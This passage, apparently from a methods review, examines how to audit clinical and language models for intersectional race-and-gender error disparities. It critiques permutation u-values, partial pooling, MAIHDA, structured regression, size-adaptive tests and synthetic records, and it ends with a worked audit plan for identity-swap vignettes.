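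The interaction is also large. Black women did worse than Black men and White women, although both of those groups did much better than White men. Adding the separate effects of race and gender to the rate for White men would predict an impossible 105% for Black women, 39 points above their actual rate. As in the earlier examples of masking, the size of the interaction doesn't show which group the model fails, which in this case was White men.

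The test set contained 247 White men and 238 White women. If about 19% of each group had surgery, as in the cohort overall, each rate is based on roughly 45 patients and the 33-point gap is more than three standard errors. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, even allowing for the fact that this pair was chosen as the most extreme. The estimate is rough because Souligne and Subbian repeated some minority records to balance the data, so there may be fewer distinct patients.

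### Comparing a gap with shuffled groups

The toolkit includes a check on whether a gap is larger than random group membership would produce. It comes from Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*. In its original form it works like this:

1. Calculate the model's error rate for each combined group, then a summary such as the largest gap between any two groups.
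2. Shuffle the race-and-gender labels among the patients, keeping each pair of labels together. Leave every patient's prediction and outcome unchanged.
3. Recalculate the summary. Any gap between these random groups is due to chance.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. Souligne and Subbian used 200 repetitions for the glaucoma model.
5. Choose a tolerance and count how often the real gap exceeds the shuffled gap by more than that. This share is the u-value, short for unfairness value.

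For example, if the real gap is 30 points and the tolerance is 10, a shuffle counts towards the u-value only if its gap is below 20 points. If 140 of 200 shuffles meet this condition, the u-value is 0.7.

Wastvedt and colleagues designed the test so that a developer has to show that unfairness is below the tolerance, as in the pessimist's test for minimum accuracy. But a low u-value means only that the gap rarely exceeds the shuffled gaps by more than the tolerance, not that chance explains the gap. Suppose a model has a 9-point gap in a huge dataset where shuffling produces gaps of half a point. Chance could hardly explain those 9 points, yet with a 10-point tolerance the u-value would be zero.

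Wastvedt and colleagues built their framework to handle a further difficulty with patient records. If a model correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors then prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. If doctors treat one group more often, that group will seem to have more false alarms. The framework therefore estimates what would have happened without treatment, by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. This works only if the records contain the information that doctors used to choose treatments.

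### The stroke model

In a second paper, *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) rebuilt two published models and applied the toolkit to them. One predicts strokes within two years in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It is a good place to look for a hidden failure because its original developers had already corrected it for race. They chose settings that reduced racial disparity and gave subgroups separate cut-offs for a "high risk" warning (*Fair prediction of 2-year stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation*).

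The gap in true positive rates was 1.8 points by race and 3.2 by gender, but 9.4 points between the combined groups. This pattern looks like masking, but chance could also explain it because the groups were small. The test set had 2,383 patients, of whom 353 had strokes. If strokes were equally common in every group, about 50 of the stroke patients were Black men and another 50 were Black women. If the model also caught about 70% of strokes in every group, the difference in true positive rates between Black men and Black women would have a standard error of about 9 points.

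The same assumptions give the gap that chance would produce on average in each comparison. The false positive rate is the share of patients without a stroke whom the model wrongly flagged:

| | Race | Gender | Combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate: observed gap | 1.8 points | 3.2 points | 9.4 points |
| True positive rate: gap expected from chance | about 4 | about 4 | about 11 |
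| False positive rate: observed gap | 10.1 points | 1.3 points | 10.3 points |
| False positive rate: gap expected from chance | about 1.5 | about 1.3 | about 4 |

Even a model that treated all four groups identically would typically show a larger gap in true positive rates than this one did. Dividing a few hundred strokes among more groups accounts for the jump from 1.8 and 3.2 points to 9.4. A real failure could still exist, since the margin of error when comparing Black men with Black women would be about 18 points either way.

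Souligne and Subbian say the gaps cover the full cohort, which could mean all 11,160 patients and not just the test set. Chance would then produce a gap of roughly 9 points between the combined groups, so the conclusion would hardly change.

The false positive rates are much more precise because far more patients had no stroke than had one, and the 10-point gap by race is more than five standard errors. Dividing the patients by gender as well barely widens this gap. An ordinary comparison by race would therefore have found the clearest disparity in the stroke model.

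Souligne and Subbian report u-values near zero for the stroke model and conclude that its disparities are comparable to those under random group membership. That is probably right for the true positive rates, but the u-value isn't evidence for it. They set the tolerance at 10 points, and a shuffled gap can't be negative, so a real gap of 9.4 points can never exceed a shuffled gap by more than the tolerance, and the u-value is automatically zero. The conclusion seems wrong for the false positive rates. A real gap of 10.3 points could exceed a shuffled gap by more than 10 only if the shuffled gap were below 0.3 points, so the check misses a racial disparity that chance can't plausibly explain.

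These calculations assume that the toolkit tests the same rates it reports, but it may not. For models without a treatment variable, the toolkit first estimates each patient's chance of the outcome from their other data, then calculates new error rates from those estimates. This could explain why the glaucoma model also had u-values near zero, even though its 33-point gap would probably have exceeded most shuffled gaps by more than 10 points. Souligne and Subbian warn that when race and gender are only weakly related to the outcome, u-values tend towards zero and a low value is not evidence of fairness.

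They also suggest that the disparities come from characteristics linked to race and gender, such as other illnesses, and not from discrimination by the model. A low u-value can't support that explanation, because shuffling the labels in the original check also breaks their link with illness. A gap caused by illness would therefore stand out from the shuffled gaps just as much as one caused by the model's use of race.

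### Models that the check did not clear

The second rebuilt model predicts bleeding in people who take common antidepressants. Of 12,850 patients, 667 had a bleed within 90 days. For missed bleeds, the u-values for the average gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.315, so these models did not pass Souligne and Subbian's check. But the groups were very small. Among 3,970 people taking citalopram, 481 were Black. If about a quarter of them were men and 5% of those men had a bleed, only about six Black men had one. Missing one more of those six bleeds would lower their true positive rate by 17 percentage points. The researchers note that the intervals for the groups overlap substantially.

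Wastvedt and colleagues found a clearer disparity in a model that one American health system used during the pandemic to identify COVID-19 patients at high risk. They compared 3,519 patients in six groups, defined by three racial categories and two age bands. The average and largest gaps both had high u-values with the 10-point tolerance. Most of the difference was between older and younger patients, with smaller differences by race within each age band, so a comparison by age alone would probably have revealed the main problem. The data on younger Black patients were too sparse to calculate an interval for missed cases.

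*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model that reads chest X-rays. The study reports that the rate at which the model wrongly found nothing abnormal differed more between combined groups than between single-attribute groups. For example, the rate differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 women, so sampling error can't explain the difference. But because both groups are women, the example shows an effect of age and doesn't show whether age matters more for women than for men.

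### Computer-written X-ray reports

Report writing resembles free-text question answering more than stroke prediction does. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one model that writes reports from chest X-rays and another that summarises doctors' reports. They compared the output with what doctors had written. One set of scores counts matching words, and another measures whether the text mentions the same findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs.

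Of 18 comparisons between combined groups, 16 were significant. Chen and colleagues highlighted the pairs with the largest gaps, which makes a significant result more likely. If they had picked the two most different of four groups each time, about one comparison in five would be significant by chance, or three or four of the 18. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain 16 significant results.

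Most of the single-attribute differences were significant too, so testing one attribute at a time would also have revealed these failures. The researchers point out that the gap in findings scores between Black men and White women was larger than the gap by race or by sex. Additive effects alone would produce this, as with the readability scores in *Dr. Bias*, so the results don't show that any group's reports are worse than the sum of the race and sex effects would predict.

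The direction of the gaps also depends on the score. Black patients' reports matched the doctors' wording better than White patients' reports, but usually matched the findings less well. The same was true of younger patients compared with older ones. Women did better than men on both scores. Part of this comes from the reports, because word scores tended to be lower when the doctor's report was longer, and findings scores tended to be higher for patients with more abnormalities. A group can therefore get a low score because its X-rays are different, even if the model is equally good at reading them. A missed enlarged heart matters more to a patient than a difference in wording, so the findings scores are the better guide to harm.

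Chen and colleagues then retrained the models to focus on the cases they handled worst in underperforming groups. The gaps shrank by more than 30%, while overall quality typically changed by less than 2%. Most differences between the highlighted combined groups were no longer significant. Adding more training cases about men had not removed the gap between men and women.

### Correcting an admission model for combined groups

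Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, asked whether correcting a model for race and gender separately is enough. Their models predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to the hospital. They used 160,016 visits to the Boston hospital in the notes study and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital in the same city.

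They measured calibration error, the average distance between predicted and actual risk. If a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of admission and the hospital admits 38, the error for those patients is 8 percentage points. Within each band of predicted risk, such as 30% to 40%, the correction moves each group's predictions towards that group's actual admission rate. It excludes any group with less than 0.1% of the visits.

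| Average error across combined groups | No correction | Race and gender separately | Combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, main hospital | 8.3 points | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Calibration error, children's hospital | 11.1 points | 8.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Missed admissions, main hospital | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

At the main hospital, correcting for combined groups reduced calibration error by 22.3%, while correcting for race and gender separately reduced it by 11.3%. (An earlier version of the study reported 21.2% and 10.6%.) At the children's hospital, the reductions were 28.3% and 22.6%, so the separate corrections achieved most of the benefit. The figures for missed admissions come from a different method, which retrains the model to reduce the highest miss rate in any group. Overall accuracy barely changed in most tests.

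The extra improvement is indirect evidence of interactions between race and gender. If each group's calibration error were a race effect plus a gender effect, completely removing the average error for each race and each gender would leave nothing for a combined correction to fix. But neither correction was complete, because the method aimed for an error of at most 1 point on the data used to build the model, and the error on other visits stayed far above that. The combined correction might have done better partly because it could make finer adjustments. Lett and colleagues could test this by running the same correction on random groups of the same sizes.

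They repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the visits, and most of the differences they highlight had p-values below 0.001. Because every split reuses the same visits, these p-values show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky split, but not that another hospital would get the same benefit.

For Black women at the main hospital, the calibration error was 10.2 points after the separate corrections and 8.9 after the combined one. Chance should account for less than a point of either figure, because these women made many thousands of visits. For American Indian and Alaska Native men, the error fell from 11.9 to 9.7 points, but they made only about 160 visits. Each test set had about 80 of these, or about eight for each of the ten risk bands. Even a perfectly calibrated model could easily show an error of about 9 points on a sample that small, so most of the error measured for these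 men may be noise.

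## Methods for estimating error rates in small combined groups

An auditor with only 25 answers about a group can leave the group out, estimate its error rate partly from other groups, or collect more answers. Methods exist for all three, but several can hide the failure the auditor is looking for.

### Minimum group sizes

The simplest procedure is to drop every group below a minimum size and calculate confidence intervals that work for small samples for the rest. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a free toolbox that does this for medical imaging models. The user sets the minimum group size and the maximum number of attributes to combine. The toolbox calculates Wilson intervals for accuracy and similar rates.

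meval limits the number of tests by comparing each group with people who differ from it on every attribute. For example, it would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over, and Black women with men who are not Black. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 10, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on until one fails. This correction is never stricter than Bonferroni's and gives the same protection against false positives.

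Comparing opposite groups is a poor way to find masking. In the earlier example of complete masking, Black women and White men had the same high error rate, and Black men and White women had the same low one. The toolbox would compare Black women with White men, and Black men with White women, and find no difference. A user would notice the masking only by reading the four error rates.

A minimum group size also removes the groups that an intersectional analysis is supposed to examine. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes that includes 2,689 women but only six Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by race, gender and age have fewer than 25 patients.

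A minimum group size hid a real effect in one study. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate the personality, anxiety and depression of 10,000 invented Indian people. They tested only combinations of two attributes that at least 50 of these people shared, which excluded 47 combinations of caste and socioeconomic status. When they changed the identity labels on the same invented people, they found an interaction between caste and socioeconomic status in 12 of 13 models.

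### Partial pooling

Partial pooling keeps the small group and estimates its rate partly from its own data and partly from related groups:

> estimate = weight × group's own rate + (1 − weight) × rate predicted from related groups
>
> weight = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here, s is the standard error of the group's own rate, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates around the prediction. The group's own data get more weight when groups differ a lot, which makes τ large, and less weight when the group has few answers, which makes s large.

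Suppose a model answers 15 of 25 questions about Black women correctly (60%), and its accuracy for related groups is 85%. The standard error of the 60% is 9.8 points. The estimate then depends on τ:

| Assumed variation between groups (τ) | Weight on the group's own data | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4% | 84% | 80% to 88% |
| 5 points | 21% | 80% | 71% to 89% |
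| 10 points | 51% | 72% | 59% to 86% |
| 20 points | 81% | 65% | 48% to 82% |

The same 25 answers can make the model's accuracy for Black women look almost normal or much worse. If the true accuracy is 60%, the first two intervals miss it by more than ten points.

Researchers usually estimate τ from the data by subtracting the spread expected by chance from the observed spread between groups. This works reasonably well with dozens of groups, but with four or eight the estimate is very uncertain. If the observed spread is no larger than expected by chance, the estimate is zero and every group gets the predicted rate.

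The standard error is also uncertain in a small group, so Herlihy and colleagues average the variance across groups. If a typical group has 85% accuracy, this gives a standard error of 7.1 points in the example, and the estimate for τ = 10 becomes 68% instead of 72%.

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato and Akpinar, 2024) uses partial pooling to estimate language models' accuracy on individual topics within larger question sets. These estimates were consistently more precise than those made separately for each topic. Their intervals were narrower, yet contained the true accuracy about as often as they should. But intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time across many groups can still miss it for a group that is unlike the rest.

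Much of the improvement in small-group estimates may come from using other information about the questions. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, sampled a tenth of a 9,324-question benchmark, or about 27 questions for each of 34 task types. Separate estimates of one model's accuracy on each type had a typical error of 8.2 points. Pooling them towards a common average barely helped. The error fell to 5.9 points when the researchers also used each question's difficulty for earlier models and pooled most strongly between related task types.

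Difficulty would help most with patient records, where each group has different cases, and much less in an identity swap.

Kawano and colleagues choose between pooling methods by cross-validation. They hold back a fifth of the marked answers, estimate each group's error rate from the rest, and compare it with the rate in the held-back answers, correcting for noise in the latter. They warn that the marked answers must be a random sample. In one of their simulations, answers that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included, and adding more answers did not remove the resulting bias. A hospital that marks only the answers patients complained about would have the same problem, with or without pooling.

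*SureMap* (2024) extends partial pooling to data from several users of the same kind of model. Its estimates improved with even one additional dataset, so a hospital with 25 records for a rare group might get a better estimate by also using another hospital's data. However, the model may perform differently on the other hospital's patients.

### How pooling can hide an interaction

The rate predicted from related groups can be the additive prediction, which sums the separate differences for race and gender. Suppose accuracy is 89% for White men and 87% for both White women and Black men, which predicts 85% for Black women. If their observed accuracy is 60%, the interaction is a 25-point shortfall. Here, τ describes how far groups typically depart from the additive prediction. At τ = 5, the pooled accuracy for Black women is 80%, and the shortfall shrinks to about 5 points. An auditor who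 measured the interaction from pooled estimates would find that the effects of race and gender are nearly additive, largely because pooling moved the estimate toward the additive prediction.

Assuming that the effects of race and gender add together is sometimes a good starting point. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found that in American surveys from 2017 to 2021, the answers of combined groups were close to the sum of the separate differences. But those surveys recorded what people said about themselves, so the finding is weak evidence about a model's errors on questions about patients.

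Epidemiologists often use a form of partial pooling called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). It fits the separate effects of each attribute and pulls the estimate for each combined group towards their sum. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* explains that this prevents some false positives but can hide real interactions in small samples. In a hypothetical analysis of 384 groups where only one has an interaction, a summary of the whole analysis could suggest that there are none, so the tutorial recommends checking individual groups too.

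*LLM GerryMandering* found limits to MAIHDA's protection against false positives. Rahul and colleagues ran MAIHDA on 30 artificial datasets with no planted interactions, where answers were rounded to a four-point or five-point scale. MAIHDA flagged at least one combined group in 29 of them. Rounding can create small departures from additivity, which is also a concern for urgency ratings.

In simulations, *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* found that MAIHDA and purely additive models generally gave less variable but more biased estimates than separate group averages. Pooling is therefore useful for estimating how often a question-answering model fails a small group, but an auditor testing for an interaction should use the original answers.

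### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues' method, structured regression, also pools data, but it can give a combined group its own adjustment:

> predicted rate for Black women = general level + adjustment for Black patients + adjustment for women + adjustment for Black women

Auditors can add other information to the regression, such as a group's average number of previous hospital visits. The method then chooses the adjustments that make this total as small as possible:

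> sum over groups of (predicted rate − observed rate)² ÷ sampling variance + λ × sum of the sizes of all adjustments

The first part rewards predictions that are close to the observed rates, and gives less weight to small groups because their rates are less reliable. The second part penalises every adjustment. The predictions equal the separate group rates when λ (lambda) is 0, and every group gets the same rate when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by cross-validation.

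The lasso penalty sets many adjustments to exactly zero. The adjustment for Black women remains only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. With 25 answers, even a large real interaction may not improve the fit enough to keep the adjustment.

Penalised estimates are biased, so the usual intervals around them would be too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues therefore fit the regression a second time and penalise only the adjustments that the first fit removed. They repeat both fits on many artificial datasets, which they create by reshuffling the differences between predicted and observed rates.

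A test of structured regression used 73,988 hospital admissions of diabetes patients as the truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from them. A simple model predicted which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. For groups of 25 or fewer, structured regression's estimates of six performance measures were much closer to the truth than estimates made separately for each group. Two simpler forms of partial pooling did about as well as structured regression. The intervals from structured regression contained the truth about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. Narrowing a standard interval by that much would take about 56% more data.

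Herlihy and colleagues test for interactions separately, by checking whether adding interaction terms to an ordinary regression improves its fit more than chance would. In a test of five speech-recognition programs on 4,282 recordings, they found a significant interaction between race and gender (p < 0.001) when they treated the recordings as independent. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the separate effects of race and gender were still significant, but they no longer found evidence of an interaction. Treating repeated runs of one vignette as independent could create the same problem.

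The interaction test can also find an interaction where none exists. In one of the researchers' artificial datasets, the outcome depended only on how many diagnoses a patient had. The regression included that number, but the test still found a significant interaction between age and race. A significant interaction in patient records may therefore be due to differences in illness, which need to be checked.

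### Size-adaptive testing

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, test whether a group's difference from everyone else could be due to chance, and use a different method for small groups. They mainly study favourable and unfavourable decisions, but the procedure also works for right and wrong answers:

1. Count the right and wrong answers for the group and for everyone else.
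2. If all four counts are at least 30, divide the difference between the two error rates by its standard error. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.
3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian estimate instead. Start by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each side, then update both with the counts.
4. Draw thousands of pairs of error rates from the updated estimates and calculate the difference for each pair. Flag the group if the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero.

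For the group with 15 right answers out of 25, the Bayesian interval for the error rate is about 23% to 59%. If everyone else's error rate is 15%, the difference is 8 to 44 points, so the test flags the group. Partial pooling with τ = 5 put the same group's error rate at 20%, with an interval that included 15%. The results conflict because pooling assumes that a 25-point difference between groups would be extremely rare, and this test does not.

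The Bayesian step matters most in tiny groups. For a group of two people in American census data, the large-sample formula gave an interval about one percentage point wide, while the Bayesian interval ran from 19 points below everyone else's rate to 49 points above it.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated the smallest disparity their test can flag. If 30% of all decisions are unfavourable, a group of ten needs at least six unfavourable decisions. If half are unfavourable, it needs nine. Some groups are too small for any result to be significant, a range that Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the "no-power zone". For a model that errs on 15% of questions about everyone else, the same rule gives these limits:

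| Questions about the group | Errors needed to flag it | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 25 | 8 | 32% |
| 60 | 15 | 25% |

These are observed rates, and a test can't reliably detect a true rate equal to the limit. A group with a true error rate of 32% would have eight or more errors out of 25 only a little more than half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true rate would have to be nearly 40%.

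Unusually low error rates are harder to detect. If the model errs on 10% of questions overall, a group needs at least 35 questions, all answered correctly, for the test to detect a lower error rate. This makes masking difficult to confirm in patient records, where the group whose low error rate offsets the failure may be small.

The starting assumption in step 3 pulls the estimates for small groups towards an error rate of 50%, which is too high for most medical tests. A group of ten with a true error rate of 15% would have four or more errors 5% of the time, so the procedure would wrongly flag it as worse twice as often as the intended 2.5%. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that even a flat starting assumption is a choice, and auditors can replace it with one based on earlier data. The procedure also tests each group separately, so an auditor with many groups still needs a multiple-comparison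 correction.

### Synthetic patient records

Collecting more data avoids the assumptions of pooling, but real patients from rare groups may take years to find. van Breugel and colleagues proposed generating artificial ones instead. Their method, 3S, has four steps:

1. Train a generator on the real test records, so that it learns how age, illness, outcome and other columns go together.
2. Ask it for a large number of artificial records from the small group.
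3. Run the model on these records and calculate its accuracy.
4. Repeat with several independently trained generators, and use the spread of their results as the uncertainty.

The last step is essential because an ordinary interval based on 10,000 artificial records would be very narrow, even if the generator was trained on data from only 25 real people in the group.

The researchers tested 3S on five medical and financial datasets. For combined groups, its accuracy estimates were off by 11.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 when they used only the real test records. They left out combined groups with fewer than 100 records, so the result doesn't cover the smallest groups. They warn that the method may fail with very few samples.

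The choice of generator also affects how accurate the estimates are. In one dataset, two racial groups each made up 1% of the records. The accuracy estimates for these groups were off by about 1 point with the best generator, but by 26 or 27 points with another type. The researchers could identify the better generator by comparing its output with held-back real records.

The improvement comes from patterns that the generator learns from the whole dataset and applies to the small group. 3S is therefore partly a form of pooling and carries a similar risk. If Black women's cases differ from everyone else's in a way that 25 real records barely show, the artificial records may not reflect that difference.

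3S is built for tables with fixed columns, such as blood pressure and diagnosis. A medical question also needs a consistent story and a correct answer. If a program generates both, some of the model's apparent errors will be errors in the answer key.

### Writing new vignettes

For question answering, writing more vignettes for an identity swap is usually better. A doctor writes a case whose correct answer doesn't depend on race or gender, a second doctor checks it, and a program inserts each profile. Each new vignette adds one question about every group, however rare. The answer key comes from medical knowledge, so a shortage of Black women in past data doesn't affect it.

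New questions written by doctors cover only the cases the doctors thought of. Real patients may describe pain in unfamiliar words, leave out an important symptom, speak through an interpreter or arrive late in an illness. These things can vary between groups and may cause a model to fail even if the words "Black woman" don't affect its answers, but an identity swap deliberately removes such differences.

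Asking a language model to write the patient's words doesn't solve this. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* found that models represent combined identities along only one or two dimensions. A hundred simulated Black women might therefore be variations on one or two stereotypes. Real patients' messages, used with permission, would be a better source of wording. An auditor could also test the model on a smaller set of real records and report those results separately.

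### An audit plan for eight profiles

The following plan tests whether a model makes more errors about Black women than about other patients. It uses the same eight profiles as Q-Pain (Black, White, Hispanic and Asian women and men) and treats a difference of five percentage points as important.

1. Prepare 600 vignettes from many areas of medicine. Two doctors confirm that the right answer is the same for all eight profiles. Xiao and colleagues found 801 suitable questions in one exam collection, so 600 is realistic, but newly written cases are safer because the model can't have memorised them.
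2. Ask the model about every vignette with every profile three times, which makes 14,400 answers. Average the three runs, so that each vignette gives one error rate per profile.
3. Before running the model, write down the main comparison: the error rate for Black women minus the average error rate for the other seven profiles.
4. If that difference is significant at the 5% level, test the interaction, also at the 5% level. Fixing this order in advance removes the need to correct these two tests for each other.
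5. Compare each of the other seven profiles with the rest in the same way, using a Bonferroni correction for seven comparisons.

The main comparison uses all seven other profiles as the reference group, rather than White men alone, because White men could have an equally high error rate. The larger reference group also makes the comparison more precise.

The number of vignettes depends on how often the model's results change between profiles. The following table assumes that any two profiles give different results (one right, one wrong) on 20% of vignettes. It shows the smallest true differences that the audit would detect 80% of the time:

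| Vignettes | Black women against the other profiles | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.5 points | 8.4 points |
| 600 | 3.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,200 | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |

A pilot with 50 vignettes can check the 20% assumption. If much of the change is random, averaging three runs will reduce it and allow the audit to detect smaller differences. With 600 vignettes, the main comparison has enough power for a five-point difference, but the interaction test has slightly too little. An auditor mainly interested in the interaction would need about 840 vignettes.

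For each vignette, the interaction is:

> (Black woman's error rate − Black man's error rate) − average of the same difference for the other three races

If the model errs only for the Black woman, the result is 1. If it errs for all four women and none of the men, the result is 0, because gender alone explains the errors. The auditor averages the results over the 600 vignettes, then recalculates the average several thousand times, each time randomly reversing the signs of some results. The interaction is significant if fewer than 5% of the recalculated averages are at least as far from zero as the original. This assumes that the vignettes are independent and that, without an interaction, positive and negative results of the same size are equally likely.

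This test is a simplified version of the one Rahul and colleagues recommend. They criticise a common alternative that reports intersectional bias whenever a combined group does worse than each of its attributes alone, even though additive effects can produce the same pattern. The usual significance test doesn't solve this problem because it shuffles the identity labels, which tests only whether identity matters at all. In 150 artificial datasets without interactions, this approach wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 combined groups. Their method, which keeps the separate effects and randomises only what is left, flagged an average of 0.09.

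They also found that the direction of an interaction could depend on the wording of the prompt. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with the profile stated another way, such as by a name instead of a label, and report both results.

To claim that single-attribute checks missed the failure, the auditor has to show that the gender and race gaps were both within tolerance. With 600 vignettes, the 95% margin is about 1.8 points for the gender gap and 2.1 for the gap between Black patients and everyone else. Suppose the model's error rate is five points higher for Black women than for the other seven profiles, which all have the same rate. The gender gap would be about 1.3 points and the race gap 2.5, so both intervals would lie within a five-point tolerance. The auditor could then support the claim that the model fails Black women while passing both single-attribute checks.

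The report should give all eight error rates with their intervals, whatever the tests find. Some groups will be inconclusive. With the correction for seven comparisons, the margin for each of the other profiles is about 3.7 points. If the model does two points worse on Asian women, the auditor could write:

> The error rate for Asian women was 2.0 points higher than the average for the other profiles (corrected 95% interval from 1.7 points lower to 5.7 points higher; 600 vignettes). This is not clear evidence of a difference, but a difference of five points remains possible.

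If the estimate stayed at two points, slightly more than 900 vignettes would be enough to rule out a five-point difference.
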